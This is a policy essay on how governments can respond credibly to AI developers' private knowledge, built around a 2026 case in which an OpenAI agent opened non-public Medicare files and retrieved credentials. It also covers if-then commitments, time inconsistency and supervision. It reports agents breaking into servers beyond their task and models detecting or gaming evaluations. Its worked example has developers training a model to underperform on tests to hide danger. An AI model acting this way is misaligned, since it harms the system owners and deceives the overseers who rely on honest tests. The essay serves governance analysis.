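# How governments can respond credibly to signs of AI developers' private capabilities

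## What the developer knows and the government has to guess

Companies that build the most capable AI systems usually learn what those systems can do before any government does. They train the models, run the first tests and keep the logs of what went wrong. A government that wants to prevent serious harm, such as from a system that can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, has to act on evidence that arrives late and in pieces. Much of that evidence comes from the company the government may end up restricting. The government can decide on its response before the evidence comes in, or wait and judge each case separately. It can also choose how much to spend on its own investigations. Its announcements will change little unless developers believe them. A 2026 case from Australia illustrates how wide the gap in knowledge can be.

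### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents opened non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step.) OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

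Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model a harmless question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and accessed material that the public was not allowed to see. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the company's account, in which the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The company had never intended to release the model, which ran without all the safeguards used on OpenAI's public products.

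Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more precise timeline, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Canberra time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. OpenAI then emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security officials nine days after the email arrived.

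The delay therefore has several causes, which call for different remedies. For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI did not know either. It had the evidence in its own records but only looked for it after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US platform for AI research, in July. OpenAI then knew for four weeks before Canberra did. This was *private information* in the strict sense, meaning something the developer knows about its system and the government does not. The earlier eight weeks are arguably more worrying, because a duty to report would not have shortened them. The government itself was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

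Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

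### What developers learn first

A developer knows more than the government even before the system exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company knows before it starts a large training run: the planned dates, the amount of computation, the make-up of the training data, the location of the computing cluster, the level of ability it expects the model to reach and whether that level comes near any danger threshold. Belfield argues that companies could share this information with little effort because they already have it, since nobody starts such an expensive project without a plan. The forecast of ability can still be wrong, and the developer's staff are the people in a position to see surprises during training.

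The gap widens once there is a model to test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of what developers could report to governments. It lists the results of safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave; harms that nearly happened; and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or help with weapons. It also lists cases where the company's own safety procedures failed or staff did not adopt them. An outside tester could in principle find a dangerous ability by examining the model, but could not learn that way that someone had skipped a review.

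Developers also hold the logs. Information Age reports that in early October OpenAI was searching around 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The company used its own AI models to do much of the reading. A developer's advantage over a government is therefore partly knowledge and partly the ability to search its logs, and the Medicare case suggests that a developer may not use that ability until something embarrassing prompts it.

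### The signals that reach a government

A *warning signal* is any evidence the government receives that a system may be dangerous. A dangerous system may produce no signal, and a harmless one may produce evidence that looks bad.

Test results come from developers and increasingly from governments' own testers. Their main weakness is that a test examines a system in one set-up. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, an expert commenting on an agent's attack in July 2026 pointed out that the danger had built up over a sequence of actions, which no single benchmark score can capture, and that the same system may behave very differently with other tools, more time or fewer safeguards. Models can also notice that they are being tested. In August 2025, EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025), a press release written to criticise Australian policy, quoted an outside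 researcher on GPT-5, then OpenAI's new flagship. The model reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations so regularly that the researcher found it hard to tell honest behaviour from behaviour meant to pass. Both problems make a system look safer than it is. It is also easy to make a system look more dangerous than it is, because testers who remove a model's safeguards to study its underlying abilities may find some that customers of the finished product will never be able to use.

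Records of incidents are lopsided, though incidents may seem like firmer evidence because they have already happened. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from systems already in use but left out near misses, vulnerabilities and anticipated risks. The Medicare breach came from an unreleased model and did no known harm to a patient, so a database with that scope might well have missed it.

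Officials can also read too much into an incident. OpenAI's statement named four Australian public bodies. At Services Australia, the model ran commands on a government server. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have already been public, according to IT-Online. Simply counting four incidents gives these two equal weight. It is also unclear how much even the worst incident, the Services Australia breach, reveals about the model. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", which is reassuring about the model's skill, but it is less reassuring that the breach required so little.

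Sometimes the victim alerts the authorities. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, according to *sept 2026 update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance. This works only if the victim notices the attack, and Services Australia had not.

Reports from developers have a different weakness, because the developer decides when to write and what to include. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) followed on 28 September with an apology and a fuller account, which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The difference could be explained by an honest mistake in an early review or by something worse, and an official reading the first email had no way to tell. Kwon said the company had learned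 that it is better to inform people even with partial information. That is probably right, but governments that get faster reports should expect more errors of this kind.

Another difficulty is that routine reports may describe how a developer looks for danger without giving the results, which a government would still need. For example, under a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, OpenAI has described how it assesses risk before releasing a model. The passage in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mentions red-teaming, internal tests and evaluations of chemical, biological and cyber risks.

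Leaks and press stories reveal what a company would rather have kept private. In September 2026 OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for AI behaviour that nobody intended. Without a standard, it is hard to tell whether a silent developer has had no incidents or saw no reason to mention them. Leaks also have drawbacks, because the source chooses which facts to pass on and the government has to react in public at short notice. Belfield argues that governments are prone to overreact when they first hear of a powerful model from its maker's announcement.

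Belfield also suggests checking signals against each other as a partial remedy. The length of a training run, the computation used, the size of the dataset and the expected ability should be roughly in proportion, because *scaling laws* link the size of a training run to the model's performance. Officials can trust each figure more if all four fit together, and have grounds to ask questions if they don't. The check helps against careless or dishonest reports, but it concerns general ability, and two models of equal size can differ a good deal in specific abilities such as breaking into someone else's server.

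### Deciding before or after the signal

A government can choose its response to such evidence before or after it arrives. *Commitment* means fixing the response in advance, so that the government carries it out even if it later prefers something else. A law that automatically halts a release after a stated test result, and that no minister can waive, would come close to this, but a speech promising firm action would not. *Discretion* means choosing the response after the signal arrives, based on what looks best at that point.

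Australia used its discretion in responding to the portal breach. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian, the government set up a task force, ordered an urgent review, and in November accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider requiring developers to report incidents within a fixed time. By then Albanese was describing the privacy consequences as minor. Waiting let the government learn this before deciding how to respond, but it also meant that OpenAI had no settled Australian response to take into account in June, July and August.

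A government may want to bind itself to a response it could later regret because of *time inconsistency*, which arises when a policy is best to announce beforehand but not best to carry out afterward. Suppose a government wants quick reports of incidents and promises to go easy on developers that send them. Before any incident, the promise makes sense because it encourages reports. Once an alarming report arrives, however, the government has the information, voters are angry, and a heavy fine looks attractive. Developers that expect this will keep quiet, and the promise will achieve nothing. Threats can fail in the same way. A government may threaten to shut down a useful service if its owner hides a fault, but once the owner has hidden one, the threat has already failed to deter and the shutdown would mostly hurt customers. A response is credible if developers expect the government to carry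 it out when the time comes.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own, given what the others do. Developers and officials are each guessing what the other will do, and they can end up in a bad equilibrium that neither can improve alone. For example, if officials ignore every report, developers have no reason to put effort into writing informative ones, and if the reports are uninformative, officials are right to ignore them.

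### A running example

A small model illustrates which quantities matter and in what direction. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

In this example, a developer has built an AI system, and one in ten such systems is dangerous. The developer knows whether its system is dangerous, but the government knows only the odds and must either allow the system or restrict it. Society's losses in each case are as follows:

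| | Government allows it | Government restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system | 50 | 0 |
| Safe system | 0 | 10 |

The 10 stands for the benefits people forgo when the government restricts a harmless product. The developer also loses 20 from a restriction, whichever kind of system it has, but the government does not count this private loss in its total.

Before deciding, the government may receive an *alarm*, a warning, which may be wrong, that the system is dangerous. A dangerous system triggers an alarm 80% of the time, and a safe system triggers a *false alarm* 20% of the time. The *response rate* is the chance that an alarm leads to a full restriction. It can also represent the severity of the restriction.

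The developer of a dangerous system can make it safe through *precaution*, which costs 10, or hide the danger through *concealment*. For example, it might train a model to do badly on a test that the developer knows is coming. Concealment leaves the danger in place but cuts the chance of an alarm from 80% to 30%. It costs 6 where hiding is easy and 9 where it is harder.

Suppose for now that the developer is passive: it takes no precautions, hides nothing and waits for the verdict. Imagine 1,000 such systems. A hundred are dangerous, and 80 of those raise an alarm. The other 900 are safe, and 180 of those raise one too. The government therefore hears 260 alarms, of which 80 are genuine. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the same count in general form:

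P(dangerous | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

An alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 31%, so more than two alarms in three are still false. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected loss is 50*p* from allowing it and 10(1 − *p*) from restricting it. Restricting has the lower expected loss when *p* is above one in six, or about 17%. The government should therefore restrict the system after an alarm, even though the system will usually turn out to be safe. When no alarm comes, the chance of danger drops to 20 in 740, a little under 3%, and the government should allow the system.

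Average losses per system under the three simplest policies are these.

| Policy | From missed dangers | From needless restrictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Restrict after an alarm | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Even an unreliable signal is therefore quite useful, because acting on every alarm cuts the expected loss from 5.0 to 2.8. The reduction is proportional to the response rate, so acting on half of all alarms only lowers the loss to 3.9, and the best response rate is 100%.

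The result depends on the numbers. With everything else unchanged, the government should stop acting on alarms if the damage to society from a dangerous system is less than 22.5, or if fewer than one system in 21 is dangerous. People who disagree about how to treat a worrying test result often agree about the test but disagree about one of those two quantities. Someone can consistently treat most alarms as false if they think dangerous systems are very rare, or want to act on much weaker evidence if they put the damage at several hundred.

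If the developer is passive, it also makes no difference whether the government chooses its response before or after the alarm. The government will want to carry out the same policy it would have announced in advance, so there is no time inconsistency and no benefit from commitment.

That result assumes that the alarm's error rates stay the same however people respond to it. But the developer of a dangerous system has an incentive to change them. If the government always acts on alarms, that developer faces an 80% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 16. It would lose 10 by taking precautions and 6 or 9 through concealment, and each would reduce the chance of a restriction. What should the government do when the developer can anticipate its response?

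## The case for fixing the response in advance

Governments can commit in advance to how they will respond to a dangerous system, so that developers know the consequences while they can still avoid them. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI policy is the *if-then commitment*, a pledge that specified safeguards or a halt will follow if a system shows a specified capability.

### A tripwire for weapons advice

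Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. He explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank on international affairs. His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and very few of those people want to. Karnofsky worries that a future AI model could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, so that a terrorist would no longer need a human expert.

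The "if" in his example is a *tripwire capability*. A model has this capability if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10%. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

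The "then" sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run it. Both are demanding. When Karnofsky wrote, users could "jailbreak" models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their own rules, and anyone with the weights could undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development earlier, once tests showed the model approaching this capability.

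Those tests are the hard part, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group without it. Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless material. A human expert can play the part of the AI in a chat with novices to show where advice helps most, and testers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Most simply, testers can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. All of these are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky would therefore leave a buffer and start the safeguards when a model seems, from its test results, to be near the tripwire.

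The proposal is politically attractive because people can support it without agreeing on when dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them next year gets protection next year, while someone who thinks they are decades away can accept the same rule, expecting it to require little beyond the testing. It also helps developers plan, since a company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years knows which safeguards it needs by then.

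Karnofsky acknowledges limits to his proposal. The science is young, and testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has the capability. The approach works much better for catastrophes that someone can prevent at a definite point than for harms that build up from many small incidents. He doesn't expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, so he thinks regulation, and likely international coordination, will be necessary. In the meantime he accepts "escape clauses", which let a developer stop complying if a rival that follows no such rules is about to overtake it.

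### Why the best decision each time can make a worse policy

Karnofsky's reasons for deciding early are mostly practical, but economics offers a more general argument. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can do worse by making the best available decision at every moment, even if it is competent and well informed and everyone agrees on its goals. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics singled out this problem, the time inconsistency discussed in the previous section, as the paper's key insight.

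One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there. Once the houses exist, though, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. People know this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. If the government could convince everyone that it would never build levees, nobody would build houses there and the levees wouldn't be needed. Patents work in a similar way. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but a government that always did so would soon have fewer inventions.

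The mathematics needs only two periods. Let *S* be society's welfare, π₂ the policy chosen in the second period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period. People in the first period anticipate π₂, so *x*₁ depends on it. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

whereas the policy that is best from the start satisfies

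∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The additional term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters to society. A government deciding in the second period leaves it out because the earlier behaviour has already happened. The two conditions agree only if the additional term is zero, which happens if people did not respond to the expected policy or if their response made no difference to society. The passive developer in the running example did not respond, so commitment had no value there.

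A regulator of AI is in much the same position as the army engineers in Kydland and Prescott's example, who build flood defences once people have settled on a flood plain. By the time a bad test result arrives, hospitals and banks may depend on the system, and extra monitoring and a few patches may well be better than a shutdown. But the developer could foresee this when it set its safety budget, so it spent less on safety. Kydland and Prescott stress that their case for rules does not depend on policymakers being stupid or evil.

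A rule in their sense can depend on events, as long as the government settles in advance how, so an if-then commitment qualifies. They recommend simple, easily understood rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from one. They would also make rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. However, their result compares discretion with the best rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a bad rule would do better than discretion.

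### The running example when the developer responds

The same logic applies to the running example. Suppose that the owner of a dangerous system believes the government's announcement that it will restrict any system that raises an alarm, and that concealment lowers the owner's payoff by 9.

| What the owner does | Cost of doing it | Chance of an alarm | Expected loss from restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
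| Nothing | 0 | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| Concealment | 9 | 30% | 6 | 15 |
| Precaution | 10 | 20% | 4 | 14 |

Precaution gives the owner of a dangerous system the smallest loss of the three options, though not by much, because even a safe system sets off a false alarm one time in five. Every such owner therefore makes the system safe. Society then loses only the benefits of the safe systems that the government restricts by mistake, which is 20% of 10, or 2.0 per system, compared with 2.8 when the developer was passive. The ranking depends on how hard it is to hide a danger. If owners lost only 6 by hiding it, their total loss from concealment would be 12, the smallest of the three.

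The government can do better still by responding a little less often. If *r* is the response rate, the owner expects to lose 16*r* by doing nothing, 9 + 6*r* through concealment and 10 + 4*r* through precaution. Precaution beats concealment when *r* is above one half, and it is at least as good as doing nothing when *r* is five in six or more. At five in six, owners still take precautions and the government makes fewer mistaken restrictions, so the loss falls to 1.67. (At exactly five in six the owner is indifferent, so a cautious government would go slightly higher.)

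Suppose the government keeps its discretion. If all owners took precautions, no system would be dangerous and every alarm would be false. The government would see this and stop acting on alarms. Owners would then have no reason to take precautions, so dangerous systems would reappear. Some alarms would be true again, and the government would start acting on them again.

The two sides settle where neither gains by changing its behavior. The government is willing to act on some alarms and ignore others only at the break-even point found earlier, where one alarm in six is genuine and one system in 21, or 4.8%, is dangerous. Out of 21 systems, the dangerous one produces 0.8 alarms on average and the 20 safe ones produce 4 in total, so 0.8 out of 4.8 alarms, or one in six, are genuine. Since one system in ten starts out dangerous, nearly half of the owners who could have made their systems safe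 do not. The government is indifferent between acting on an alarm and ignoring it, so its loss is the same as if it allowed everything, which is 50 × 1/21, or 2.38.

| Policy | Systems left dangerous | Society's loss | Loss if spending on precaution counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to every alarm | 0% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixed response to five alarms in six | 0% | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Discretion | 4.8% | 2.38 | 2.90 |

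Under discretion, owners must also be indifferent between taking precautions and doing nothing, so the government must act on five alarms in six, the same rate as under the best fixed rule. It achieves less than the committed government despite acting equally often. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's best-known application, a central authority that keeps its discretion ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment than one that commits to a rule.

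The main totals leave out both what developers spend on precautions and what they lose from restrictions. The last column adds the spending on precautions. By that measure, the five-in-six rule still does better than discretion, but responding to every alarm does slightly worse. The example therefore supports fixing the response in advance more strongly than it supports choosing the harshest fixed response.

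It also shows why a fixed response is hard to maintain. When the rule works perfectly, officials restrict only safe systems, and they know it. Each restriction causes a loss of 10 and prevents no harm that anyone can point to. The benefit is that owners have already fixed their dangerous systems, and it lasts only as long as developers expect the government to keep imposing restrictions that look pointless.

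### Investment under a promised policy

The running example treats precaution as a single choice made at one moment, but developers can also wait. Better security or a new way to screen a model's answers can take years to build, and a company that isn't sure what the government will eventually require has a reason to delay that work until it finds out.

Choi, Schlom and Zhu study this kind of waiting in *Providing Certainty* (2026). In their opening example, a firm can invest at a cost of 6, either now or next period, and earns 1 in each period after investing. The government will also pay it a subsidy, whose size may depend on whether public money turns out to be cheap or expensive, each with a chance of one half. The government would prefer to pay 8 if money is cheap and nothing if it is expensive. Under that plan, the firm's expected profit is zero if it invests now and 1.5 if it waits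 and invests only if the subsidy arrives, so it waits. The government does better to promise 5 if money is cheap and 3 if it is expensive. The average subsidy is the same, but waiting is no longer more profitable, so the firm invests at once.

In the model's example, the steadier subsidy costs the government 5.5 on average instead of 4, because it pays out more when money is expensive. The firm gains nothing from the change. Both sides could do better if the government could make the subsidy depend on when the firm invests, but Choi and colleagues assume it cannot.

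Several of the paper's assumptions fit AI regulation badly. All information in the model is public, whereas the problem here stems from developers' private information. The modelled policy, such as a subsidy or a guaranteed purchase, benefits firms that have invested and, in the main model, does not affect firms that never invest. A restriction on dangerous systems would mainly hurt firms that did not invest in safety. The model also assumes that the government can commit, so the paper does not explain how to make a promise believable. Its results are at most suggestive for threats. The closest match in AI would be a promised reward, such as a guarantee that developers who meet a published security standard by a certain date may sell to government agencies whatever happens to the budget.

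Kydland and Prescott make a looser version of the point that does cover threats. They suspected that companies in the 1970s were holding back from developing new sources of oil because those companies expected price controls later. A developer that expects arbitrary restrictions whatever it does has a similar reason to do less on safety. A fixed rule under which precautions reliably lower the risk of restriction would remove that reason.

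### Wrong capabilities and weak tests

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has operated under a policy of if-then commitments since September 2023. Its experience is evidence on two objections to fixed rules, one of which is that the people writing a rule may name the wrong capability.

Anthropic's first policy set a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, and crossing it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further evaluation, because it had concluded that the abilities described did not call for those safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the change. The 2026 version changed the list of dangers again. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the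 research group GovAI, it added sabotage by AI systems, removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and dropped its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. A few months after that version, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government server.

Karnofsky replies in the Carnegie Endowment primer that different dangers often call for the same safeguards, so a rule with the wrong trigger can still provide useful protection. Securing model weights, for example, helps against almost any misuse by a thief. The argument applies less well to the Medicare breach, where nobody stole anything from OpenAI and the model was running on the company's own account. A better reply may be that a rule for one danger leaves the government free to use its judgment about others. Naming the wrong capability would then mostly waste effort, provided officials do not treat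 the list as complete.

The second objection is that tests may be too poor to trigger a rule. In the post announcing its 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Another threshold concerned models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked.

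A defender of fixed rules can answer that a rule's trigger must be observable but can sometimes be wrong. In the running example, more than two in three alarms are false to begin with, and the fixed response still works. The government can tie the rule to the test result, with a buffer, and accept that some harmless systems will trigger it. Anthropic did something like this when it was unsure, applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

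Fixing the response in advance encourages precaution only if the test distinguishes safe systems from dangerous ones well enough. In the example, precaution costs the developer 10 and a restriction costs it 20, so precaution is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a restriction by at least 50 percentage points. With the test in the example, precaution lowers that chance by 60 points, from 80% to 20%. If the test raised false alarms 35% of the time instead, precaution would cost the developer more than doing nothing, even if the government acted on every alarm.

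Another drawback of tying a rule to a named test is that tests go out of date. Anthropic gave this as a reason in 2024 when it dropped tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was still far from the threshold. That puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but someone then has to judge the argument, which brings back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

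### A pledge its author can rewrite

The most prominent objection is that the party making a commitment can change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It also turned demanding standards, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing model weights, into industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic hopes to promote but does not promise to follow alone.

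Anthropic still makes some firm promises. It promises to keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will also delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads all competitors and it cannot make a strong argument that its model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies.

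Anthropic's main reason is a *collective action problem*, in which parties acting alone do badly although all would gain by acting together. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Anthropic also cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest of its security levels as not currently possible. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy costs or a pause.

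That last problem would arise under any rule that lets the developer judge its own case. The rest is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency, in which a promise that looked best in 2023 no longer looked best in 2026. It is a mild one because Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels that would have been hardest to meet, and explained its reasons openly. The old policy had also done some good. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

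People still disagree about whether there had been a commitment at all. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed for weaker safeguards if rivals did not match them. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself in advance. In the comments, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did exactly that. The critic argued that a promise to pause under a given condition is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Karnofsky answered that his plan had always depended on such policies leading to regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now put no trust in any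 developer's safety pledges. Williams and Freund, who came to support the revision on balance, had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

The critic is right about the logic. If someone can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, the promise should change others' expectations only to the extent that withdrawing it would be embarrassing. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and another officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new rules take effect.

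Unlike such a pledge, a statute would also bind a developer's domestic competitors, which would remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for retreating. A regulator or a court could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Legislators would have to vote publicly to change the rule, and they could build in a delay. Anthropic says that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Laws in California, New York and the European Union, which Anthropic says its policy helped inspire, have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but that is well short of requiring a release to be halted after a stated test result.

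Some of Anthropic's difficulties would remain under a statute. The tests would be just as ambiguous, and the law would not cover foreign competitors. A legal duty to provide security that nobody knows how to provide would amount to a ban on the models it covered, and legislators would come under heavy pressure to relax it. The legislature could repeal the law, or an agency could decline to enforce it. But a statute makes going back on a commitment slower and more visible, and it takes that decision away from the company that would profit from it. Whether that is enough depends on how governments behave when the time comes to carry out a threat.

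## The case for keeping discretion

A fixed response requires someone to write a sensible rule before the danger appears, and people who favour discretion doubt that anyone can. Anthropic knew its own models better than any legislature could, and still replaced one of its thresholds after 13 months. Supporters of discretion would rather have well-informed officials judge each warning signal as it comes.

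### Supervision on the model of banking

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI article, Wills proposes that governments treat the leading AI companies much as they treat banks. *Supervision*, in his sense, gives public servants the power to gather information a company has not published and wide discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and examine a new product before it goes on sale. If something worries them, they can start with informal guidance, then demand changes, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement.

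For AI, Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. The company would send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more or sit in on internal meetings. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, where companies also know more than the state and failures can do serious harm.

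*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, describes this in practice. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors of large banks spend most of their time reading reports, some of them daily. They also meet managers and ask how they became comfortable with a particular decision. They mainly check whether the bank manages risk properly, and examine the underlying data when an answer looks inadequate or misleading. Supervision this intensive exists only in finance and nuclear power because it is expensive. The essay argues that the AI industry could support it, since only three to six US companies work at the frontier.

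Continuous supervision would also cover systems that a rule tied to product releases would miss. OpenAI never meant to release the model that opened the Medicare files, so such a rule would not have applied to it. A supervisor with access to the company's logs could have asked about them in June or July. It is unclear whether that would have helped, because OpenAI had not looked for the breach in its own logs, and supervisors rely on companies to sort and summarise far more material than a small team can read.

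*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could work. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. His claim that it meets the first is the easiest to dispute, because a fixed rule tied to a good test might work just as well.

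The success of supervision depends largely on its staff. Supervisors need enough technical expertise to question a developer's engineers, but governments rarely match industry salaries. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will attract some experts anyway. He would limit supervision to the most serious risks and to companies building the most capable systems. He would also protect the information supervisors collect, since a government office holding several developers' secrets is an obvious target for hackers.

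### Building the capacity to act before deciding how to act

Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, are more reluctant to regulate now. In *Radical Optionality*, they recommend that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while preparing to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

The case for keeping discretion starts from the possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, so detailed rules written today will probably be wrong. But the systems will have military uses, which makes some government oversight inevitable. The institutions to provide it take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty before hiring anyone will be too late. Governments should therefore begin with preparations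 that would be useful in almost any future.

These preparations include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and faster hiring. One suggestion is a reserve corps of private-sector experts officials could call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because they would spend almost without limit on such measures. Given what is at stake, they would accept even a 95% chance of wasting the money. They are much more careful about harming innovation, and they expect these measures to do it very little harm.

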